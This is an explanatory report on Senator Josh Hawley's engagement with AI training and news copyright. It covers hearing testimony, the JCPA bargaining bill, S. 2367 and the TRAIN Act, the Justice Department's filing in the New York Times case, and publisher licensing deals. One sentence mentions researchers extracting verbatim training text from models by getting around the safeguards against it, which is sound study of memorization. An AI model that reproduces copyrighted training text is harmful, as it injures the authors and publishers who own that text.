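Hawley quoted OpenAI's description of regurgitation as a "rare bug" and asked each witness whether it had happened to them. Lynch said Condé Nast had many examples across several of its magazines, some word for word and others slightly paraphrased, but he included none in his answer. He also complained that chatbots attached inaccurate rankings or recommendations to the company's brands, which could damage a magazine's reputation but does not involve copying.

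LeGeyt gave an example from Hawley's own state, Missouri. KFVS-TV in Cape Girardeau had noticed its stories and graphics appearing regularly on what he called a well-known "AI-powered news aggregation app", often with no mention of the station. He did not name the app or explain how it worked, but an aggregator that carries a station's stories day after day is more likely to be fetching them from the web than reproducing them from a model's training. His other examples, from Southern California and West Virginia, also involved AI tools handling news from a station's website. All three examples are therefore weak evidence that models memorize what they train on, though the stations may have had good copyright claims.

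Coffey had better evidence of that. The New York Times had attached 100 examples of verbatim output to its complaint against OpenAI. Researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities had also extracted exact training text from models, including passages from CNN, by getting around the rules meant to prevent it. This is strong evidence that models store some text word for word, as the publishers say. OpenAI could still be right that regurgitation is rare, because the researchers were trying to cause it and neither they nor the Times measured how often it happens to ordinary users.

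### AI in the witnesses' own newsrooms

Hawley also asked whether publishers would use generative AI or replace staff with it. Lynch said Condé Nast barred articles written solely by AI, except to illustrate a story about AI, and had no plans to publish AI images or replace employees. He said the company might use the technology for internal work and for ideas. LeGeyt said stations were trying AI to turn broadcast scripts into web articles, translate stories into Spanish and sort viewers' tips. Some already used it for first drafts that a person then reviewed.

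Coffey cited a Reuters Institute survey in which 68% of newsrooms had rules on responsible AI use or were writing them. Some newsroom codes ban tools trained on other people's copyrighted work, which would be consistent with what publishers were asking of AI companies.

Coffey answered yes to the question about jobs, but blamed AI companies that took readers from publishers without paying the publishers. LeGeyt said AI would "never replace" the difficult work of live journalists and that stations could put the savings into newsgathering. Neither addressed the possibility that a publisher under financial pressure might keep the savings and employ fewer people.

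### The bargaining bill Hawley voted against

In these answers, Coffey recommended the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act (JCPA) to Hawley as a remedy. LeGeyt had praised the bill in his testimony. Competing publishers risk breaking antitrust law if they agree on a price or boycott a customer together. The JCPA would have let them do both when dealing with the largest online platforms.

Under the U.S. Senate's *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act of 2023* (2023), two or more news organizations could form a negotiating group in which each had one vote. They could bargain only with platforms that had at least 50 million monthly U.S. users. The platform's owner also had to have annual U.S. sales or a market value above $550 billion, unless the platform had a billion monthly users worldwide. If talks failed after six months, publishers other than broadcasters could demand final-offer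 arbitration, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Attorney General Mayes Urges Congress to Help Preserve Local Journalism*. In such arbitration, each side names a price and the arbitrator must pick one, which discourages extreme demands.

The talks would have covered a platform's "access" to news, which the bill defined as acquiring, crawling or indexing it. That definition is broad enough to include Google's collection of articles for AI, so publishers could have sought payment without first winning the fair use argument. But OpenAI in early 2024 was probably too small to qualify as a covered platform. The bill also excluded publications with more than 1,500 full-time employees of their own. Communications Daily's *JCPA Markup 'Blown-Up,' Bill Withdrawn After Cruz Amendment* (2022) explains that this ruled out the Washington Post but not chains that owned many local papers.

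Hawley voted against the JCPA twice in committee. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 15 to 7 on 22 September 2022, and its *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2022) records his "nay" by proxy. The committee approved a new version 14 to 7 on 15 June 2023, and its *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2023) shows that he voted no again. Blumenthal co-sponsored the bill and voted for it both times.

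The roll calls don't include reasons. At an earlier committee meeting, in September 2022, Hawley had said he would not support the bill, and he told Communications Daily, apparently about its Democratic backers, "They're in favor of censorship." Ted Cruz had warned that media and technology companies could use the negotiations to agree on which views to suppress. The 2023 text excluded the ranking, filtering and suppression of content from the negotiations. The Washington Times (2023) reported that Cruz voted for it, but that Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, still thought it would not prevent censorship.

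Public Knowledge opposed the bill for another reason, warning that it would worsen consolidation in the news business. The bill also would have done little for the bloggers Hawley talked about at the hearing. To qualify, a publication had to employ professionals and have an error-correction process. It also needed at least $100,000 a year in revenue from its editorial content, unless it belonged to a nonprofit or had a registered serial number.

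The JCPA reached the Senate calendar in July 2023 but never got a floor vote. Hawley could consistently believe that publishers were in a weak position and that the bill was the wrong way to help them. But none of his 43 written questions mentions the bill, and he did not ask the witnesses what they would propose instead.

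## The bills Hawley backed later and where payment for training stands

On 16 July 2025, eighteen months after the journalism hearing, Hawley chaired a Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism hearing on AI companies that had trained their models on pirated books and articles. He opened by alleging "the largest intellectual property theft in American history", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Too Big to Prosecute?* (2026).

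This complaint was narrower than the one publishers made in 2024, and easier to prove. The publishers had objected mostly to crawlers copying pages from their websites. Hawley was now talking about shadow libraries, which are websites that distribute pirated copies, and torrenting, a way of downloading files in which a user's computer often also uploads pieces of them to other people. Maxwell Pritt, a lawyer for authors suing Meta, testified that the company had torrented well over 200 terabytes of pirated text and uploaded more than 40 terabytes to others. Hawley displayed messages between Meta engineers, one of whom wrote that torrenting from a company laptop "doesn't feel right".

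Pritt also said that Meta had first tried to buy licences, with two people working on it part-time, and had considered spending tens or perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars. It gave up because licensing would take too long. Hawley took the sums as evidence of what the books were worth. Meta's decision to give up also lends some support to the view that licensing is too slow at this scale, although assigning two people part-time was hardly a serious attempt.

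Only one of the five witnesses, the law professor Edward Lee, defended the companies' legal position. He relied on two rulings by federal judges in California from the month before. William Alsup, in a case against Anthropic, and Vince Chhabria, in a case against Meta, both found that training on books was highly transformative and, on the evidence before them, fair use. Both also refused to count lost training fees as market harm.

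The judges disagreed about piracy. Alsup would not excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated books, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, to settle that part of the case. The settlement covered only books registered with the Copyright Office. Chhabria accepted Meta's downloading as a step towards training, but left open a claim that it had illegally distributed books to others. He also suggested that future plaintiffs might win with an argument lawyers call market dilution. He warned that AI could "flood the market" with books, articles and songs, according to Publishers Weekly's *Senate Hearing Debates AI Training on Copyrighted Works* (2025).

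Lee counted 44 pending lawsuits and advised Congress to wait for the courts to decide them. He added that American leadership in AI was in the national interest. Hawley replied, "It may impoverish American citizens, but it will benefit American corporations." Hawley had said earlier that existing law only needed enforcing, but by the end of the hearing he said, "If this isn't infringement, Congress needs to do something." He introduced a bill five days later, without waiting for the courts to rule on infringement.

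### What the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would do

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the bill, S. 2367, on 21 July 2025. It would create a federal tort, a civil wrong that the injured person can sue over. Anyone who used an individual's "covered data" without "express, prior consent" would be liable. The text is in AGORA's *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025).

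Covered data includes any information that someone could reasonably link to a specific individual, such as a location, browsing history or IP address. It also includes anything "generated by an individual" that copyright protects, registered or not. A freelance article, a blog post and a family photograph would all qualify.

Training a generative AI system counts as using the data if the system's provider sells, rents, licenses or "otherwise" uses it. Generating content that "imitates" someone's covered data also counts, which may go further than copyright. The novelist David Baldacci told the July hearing that ChatGPT had taken about five seconds to produce a plot with elements of nearly every book he had written. Copyright does not protect an author's general style, but a court might find that such a plot imitates his novels.

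Consent would have to be a clear, affirmative act that comes before the use and is specific to it. A company could not rely on consent obtained by deception, or make people accept AI training as a condition of using a product that didn't reasonably need it. If the data would go to other companies, the person would have to be shown each one's name, separately from the privacy policy and not just through a link.

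The individual could sue in federal or state court, and could also sue anyone who had aided and abetted the misuse. The defendant would have to prove that consent existed. A successful claimant would receive compensatory damages equal to the largest of three amounts:

- the claimant's actual loss
- three times the profits the defendant made from the data
- $1,000.

The court could add punitive damages, order the defendant to stop, and make it pay the claimant's legal fees. The bill would also cancel any clause signed before the dispute that forced people into private arbitration or barred them from joining a class action. Such clauses are common in the terms of online services.

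Suppose an AI company trains on a freelance reporter's article without asking her. She can prove that she lost $200 and that the company made $50 in profit from the article. She would receive $1,000 in compensatory damages, because that minimum is higher than both her loss and three times the profit ($150), and the company might also have to pay her lawyer. Under existing copyright law, if she had registered the article too late, she could expect at most $250 and would normally pay the lawyer herself.

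### How well the bill answers the 2024 hearing

In 2024 Hawley asked how "normal people" could vindicate their rights, and the bill directly addresses that question. It removes the registration requirement, makes a small claim worth bringing, and lets people with similar claims sue together. If a million people won the minimum in a class action, the company would owe $1 billion. That threat might do more to change a company's behaviour than any single lawsuit by a blogger.

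That threat would also apply to small developers and nonprofits, because the bill exempts neither. A university that released a free model under an open licence would face the same $1,000 minimum per person as Google. A rule this expensive could add to the concentration Hawley complained about in 2024.

The bill is also drafted very broadly. It applies to "any person" who collects or uses information about an individual without consent, not only to AI companies, and it has no exception for journalism. Taken literally, it would require a newspaper to get a politician's permission to report where he had been. Courts would surely use the First Amendment to prevent that, but the lack of an exception is odd in a bill that grew partly out of complaints about the treatment of journalists.

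The bill does not mention fair use. A National Law Review commentary, *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025), concluded that the bill would make the defence effectively meaningless. That is probably right, because fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, and the bill would create a separate wrong whose only listed defence is consent. An AI company might still argue that an article was never covered data because copyright does not protect it against fair use. The declaration Lynch proposed in 2024 would have left less room for that argument.

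Lynch's own company, Condé Nast, probably could not sue under the bill. The bill gives the right to sue to an "individual" but allows suits against a "person", a term that in federal law normally includes companies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2012, in *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority*, that "individual" in a law on torture meant a human being, not an organization. If courts read Hawley's bill the same way, Condé Nast could not sue over an article by a staff writer, even though copyright law treats the employer as the article's author and owner.

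The staff writer perhaps could, since she is the individual who generated it. If so, an AI company that had paid to license Condé Nast's archive might still need consent from everyone who wrote for the publisher. This is an interpretation of the bill's text, and no court has considered it. The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Ban Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) also describes a right for "any individual" whose work goes into training, but does not discuss corporate owners. It adds that the bill leaves unclear whether companies would be liable for models they have already trained.

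Hawley's own description of the bill fits the narrower reading. In his office's announcement, he was quoted as wanting "the American worker" to have a day in court and did not mention publishers.

The bill also doesn't set up the licensing framework Hawley had asked Lynch about. It has no collecting body, rates or procedure for dividing money. AI companies would have to get consent and would presumably offer to pay for it, but the bill leaves the price to them and the individual. The rules on consent might even obstruct a collective licence like the ones in music. ASCAP can license its catalogue to a new bar without first naming the bar to its members, but a collecting body for writers might have to show each member the name of every AI company in advance, and ask again whenever a new one wanted a licence.

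### The TRAIN Act

The freelance reporter in the example knew that the company had used her article, but most writers have no way to find out. Hawley also co-sponsored the Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act, which deals with this problem. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, reintroduced it on 24 July 2025, and the other co-sponsors were the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn and the California Democrat Adam Schiff. The bill would let copyright owners use an administrative subpoena to make a developer disclose training records. Welch said at Hawley's hearing that an owner would first need a reasonable suspicion of infringement.

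The TRAIN Act is more modest than S. 2367 but would be more useful to publishers, because it applies to copyright holders generally. It would not entitle anyone to payment, however. If courts decide that training is fair use, a publisher might get proof that a company copied its whole archive and still have no claim over the training. If both bills passed, a writer could use the TRAIN Act's subpoena to find evidence and S. 2367's new tort to sue.

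Neither bill had become law by late November 2026. Giella listed both as pending, along with a House version of the TRAIN Act that a Democrat and a Republican had introduced in January. If the bills do not pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats are preparing to take control of Congress, so Hawley will presumably lose his chairmanship and need a Democrat such as Blumenthal to get his bill a hearing.

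### The Trump administration takes OpenAI's side

Hawley's bill also conflicts with the policy of a president from his own party. In a March 2026 framework of recommendations for AI legislation, the White House said it believed that training on copyrighted material does not break the law, though it acknowledged that others disagreed. It urged Congress to leave the question to the courts, but S. 2367 would largely take it away from them.

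The framework suggested that Congress consider voluntary licensing or collective bargaining, so that rights holders could negotiate with AI companies "without incurring antitrust liability". But it recommended that Congress not decide when a company needs a licence. The proposal resembles the bargaining bill Hawley had voted against, but gives buyers less incentive to negotiate. Publishers could agree on a price together, but an AI company that believed it didn't have to pay for training could refuse to discuss it.

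On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department went further and filed a statement of interest supporting OpenAI in the New York Times case. Such a statement gives the government's view in a lawsuit between other parties, and the judge does not have to follow it. The department's lawyers argued that training is highly transformative and that its benefits "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026). Albanese's *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* (2026) reported that they rejected Chhabria's idea of market dilution as "deeply flawed". The lawyers argued only about training and did not claim that a chatbot's output is always lawful.

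The filing, posted by The Intercept, one of the news organizations suing OpenAI, as *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026), also contains a populist argument that Hawley might recognize. The lawyers wrote that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licence fees, and that most of the money would go to "old mainstream media companies". That is a weak reason to excuse OpenAI and Microsoft, which can afford to pay. A Times spokesman replied with similar rhetoric, accusing the administration of siding with "a handful of trillion-dollar AI companies" against American creators.

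In a footnote, the lawyers took no position on whether a licensing system was feasible, but they said that requiring one would hamper innovation. Fischer and Flynn (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the chief executive of the publisher Ziff Davis, another plaintiff, called the government's argument muddled. The lawyers' two points don't quite contradict each other, since a system can be workable and still expensive. The lawyers also noted that publishers could keep selling access to live, paywalled or proprietary material even if training were free.

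Sag, the copyright scholar who doubts that licensing can work at internet scale, agreed with most of the filing but stressed in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (2026) that the judge was "still free to ignore it". The department had spent years favouring copyright owners, according to NOTUS's *‘Darn Unusual’ DOJ Filing Has the Trump Administration on Different Path*. Fischer and Flynn's sources said the filing had surprised the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, which advise the government on copyright.

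In November seven House Democrats wrote to Attorney General Todd Blanche to ask how the filing came about. Fischer (2026), in *Scoop*, obtained the letter. The members asked for the department's drafts and the names of any outside companies that had supplied legal analysis or briefing material. They also asked why the department had intervened when the White House had said in March that the courts should decide. No Republican had joined them by 17 November. Hawley's absence means little because all the signatories were in the House.

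Hawley does not appear to have commented publicly on the filing. A month after the filing, Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), relaying a Politico report, described his "populist push" against AI as a source of conflict with Trump's hands-off approach. That description concerns AI in general and does not show what he thinks of the government's fair use argument.

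### The New York Times case in late 2026

The New York Times case is now part of a group of lawsuits before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. Both sides have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, and he had not decided by early November. The rulings by Alsup and Chhabria do not bind him, nor does a 2025 ruling by Judge Stephanos Bibas, who rejected a fair use defence in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. That case involved a legal search tool rather than generative AI, and it was before a federal appeals court in September.

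The news publishers filed a 76-page brief on 23 October, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They argued that a chatbot answering questions about the news serves the same purpose as the articles it learned from. They also said the copying was unjustified because the companies' experts had admitted that the models did not need news to work in general. That admission may help the publishers in court, but it would hurt them in a negotiation, because the companies would pay less for news they can do without.

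The news publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works and want damages for each article, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). If every work qualified, the usual statutory minimum of $750 per work would come to $8.1 billion.

OpenAI responded on 30 October by publishing extracts from 20 supportive briefs, including the government's. It left out a brief from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and supported neither side. Wikimedia argued that training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. A ruling along those lines would give publishers no payment for training, but a strong claim when answers reproduce their current articles.

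### Which publishers have been paid

The market already seems to be moving that way. Rob Kelly, who tracks licensing agreements between publishers and AI companies, had logged 99 by September 2026. He told the podcast behind The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that training was becoming less common in these deals. AI companies increasingly want current material to answer users' questions.

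Condé Nast's chief executive, Lynch, told Hawley in 2024 that the company had received nothing. It has since signed deals with OpenAI and Meta. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported the multi-year Meta agreement on 30 November, after Lynch disclosed it. He has since left the company. News Corp signed with OpenAI in 2024, in a deal reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years.

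Anthropic took longer to pay a news publisher. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company's first payment went to the Associated Press in November 2026. Ehsan links the agreement to election night, which suggests that Anthropic wanted live results more than old articles to train on.

Some publishers have both sued and made deals with AI companies. In 2025, The New York Times licensed its articles to Amazon for uses including training, for a reported $20 million to $25 million a year, while continuing its lawsuit against OpenAI. Tobitt (2026) reported in June, in *Who's suing AI and who's signing*, that the Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* had ended its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. The New York Daily News, the Chicago Tribune, Ziff Davis, The Intercept and the nonprofit Center for Investigative Reporting have also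 sued OpenAI. Book publishers sued Meta and Google in 2026.

Much less is known about small outlets. Kelly's 99 deals are few compared with the more than 2,200 publishers in the News/Media Alliance alone, although one deal can cover many titles. Fairly small newsrooms can sue, as The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting have done, but a pending lawsuit brings in no money. Publishers are also trying to agree on common standards for licensing deals through a coalition called SPUR, which the New York Times joined in October (Tobitt, 2026, *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR*). Standard terms could save a local paper some legal costs, but they would not require anyone to buy from it.

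Data brokers resell content scraped from websites, a trade worth an estimated $1 billion. Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, found that very little of that money reaches the newsrooms that produced the content.
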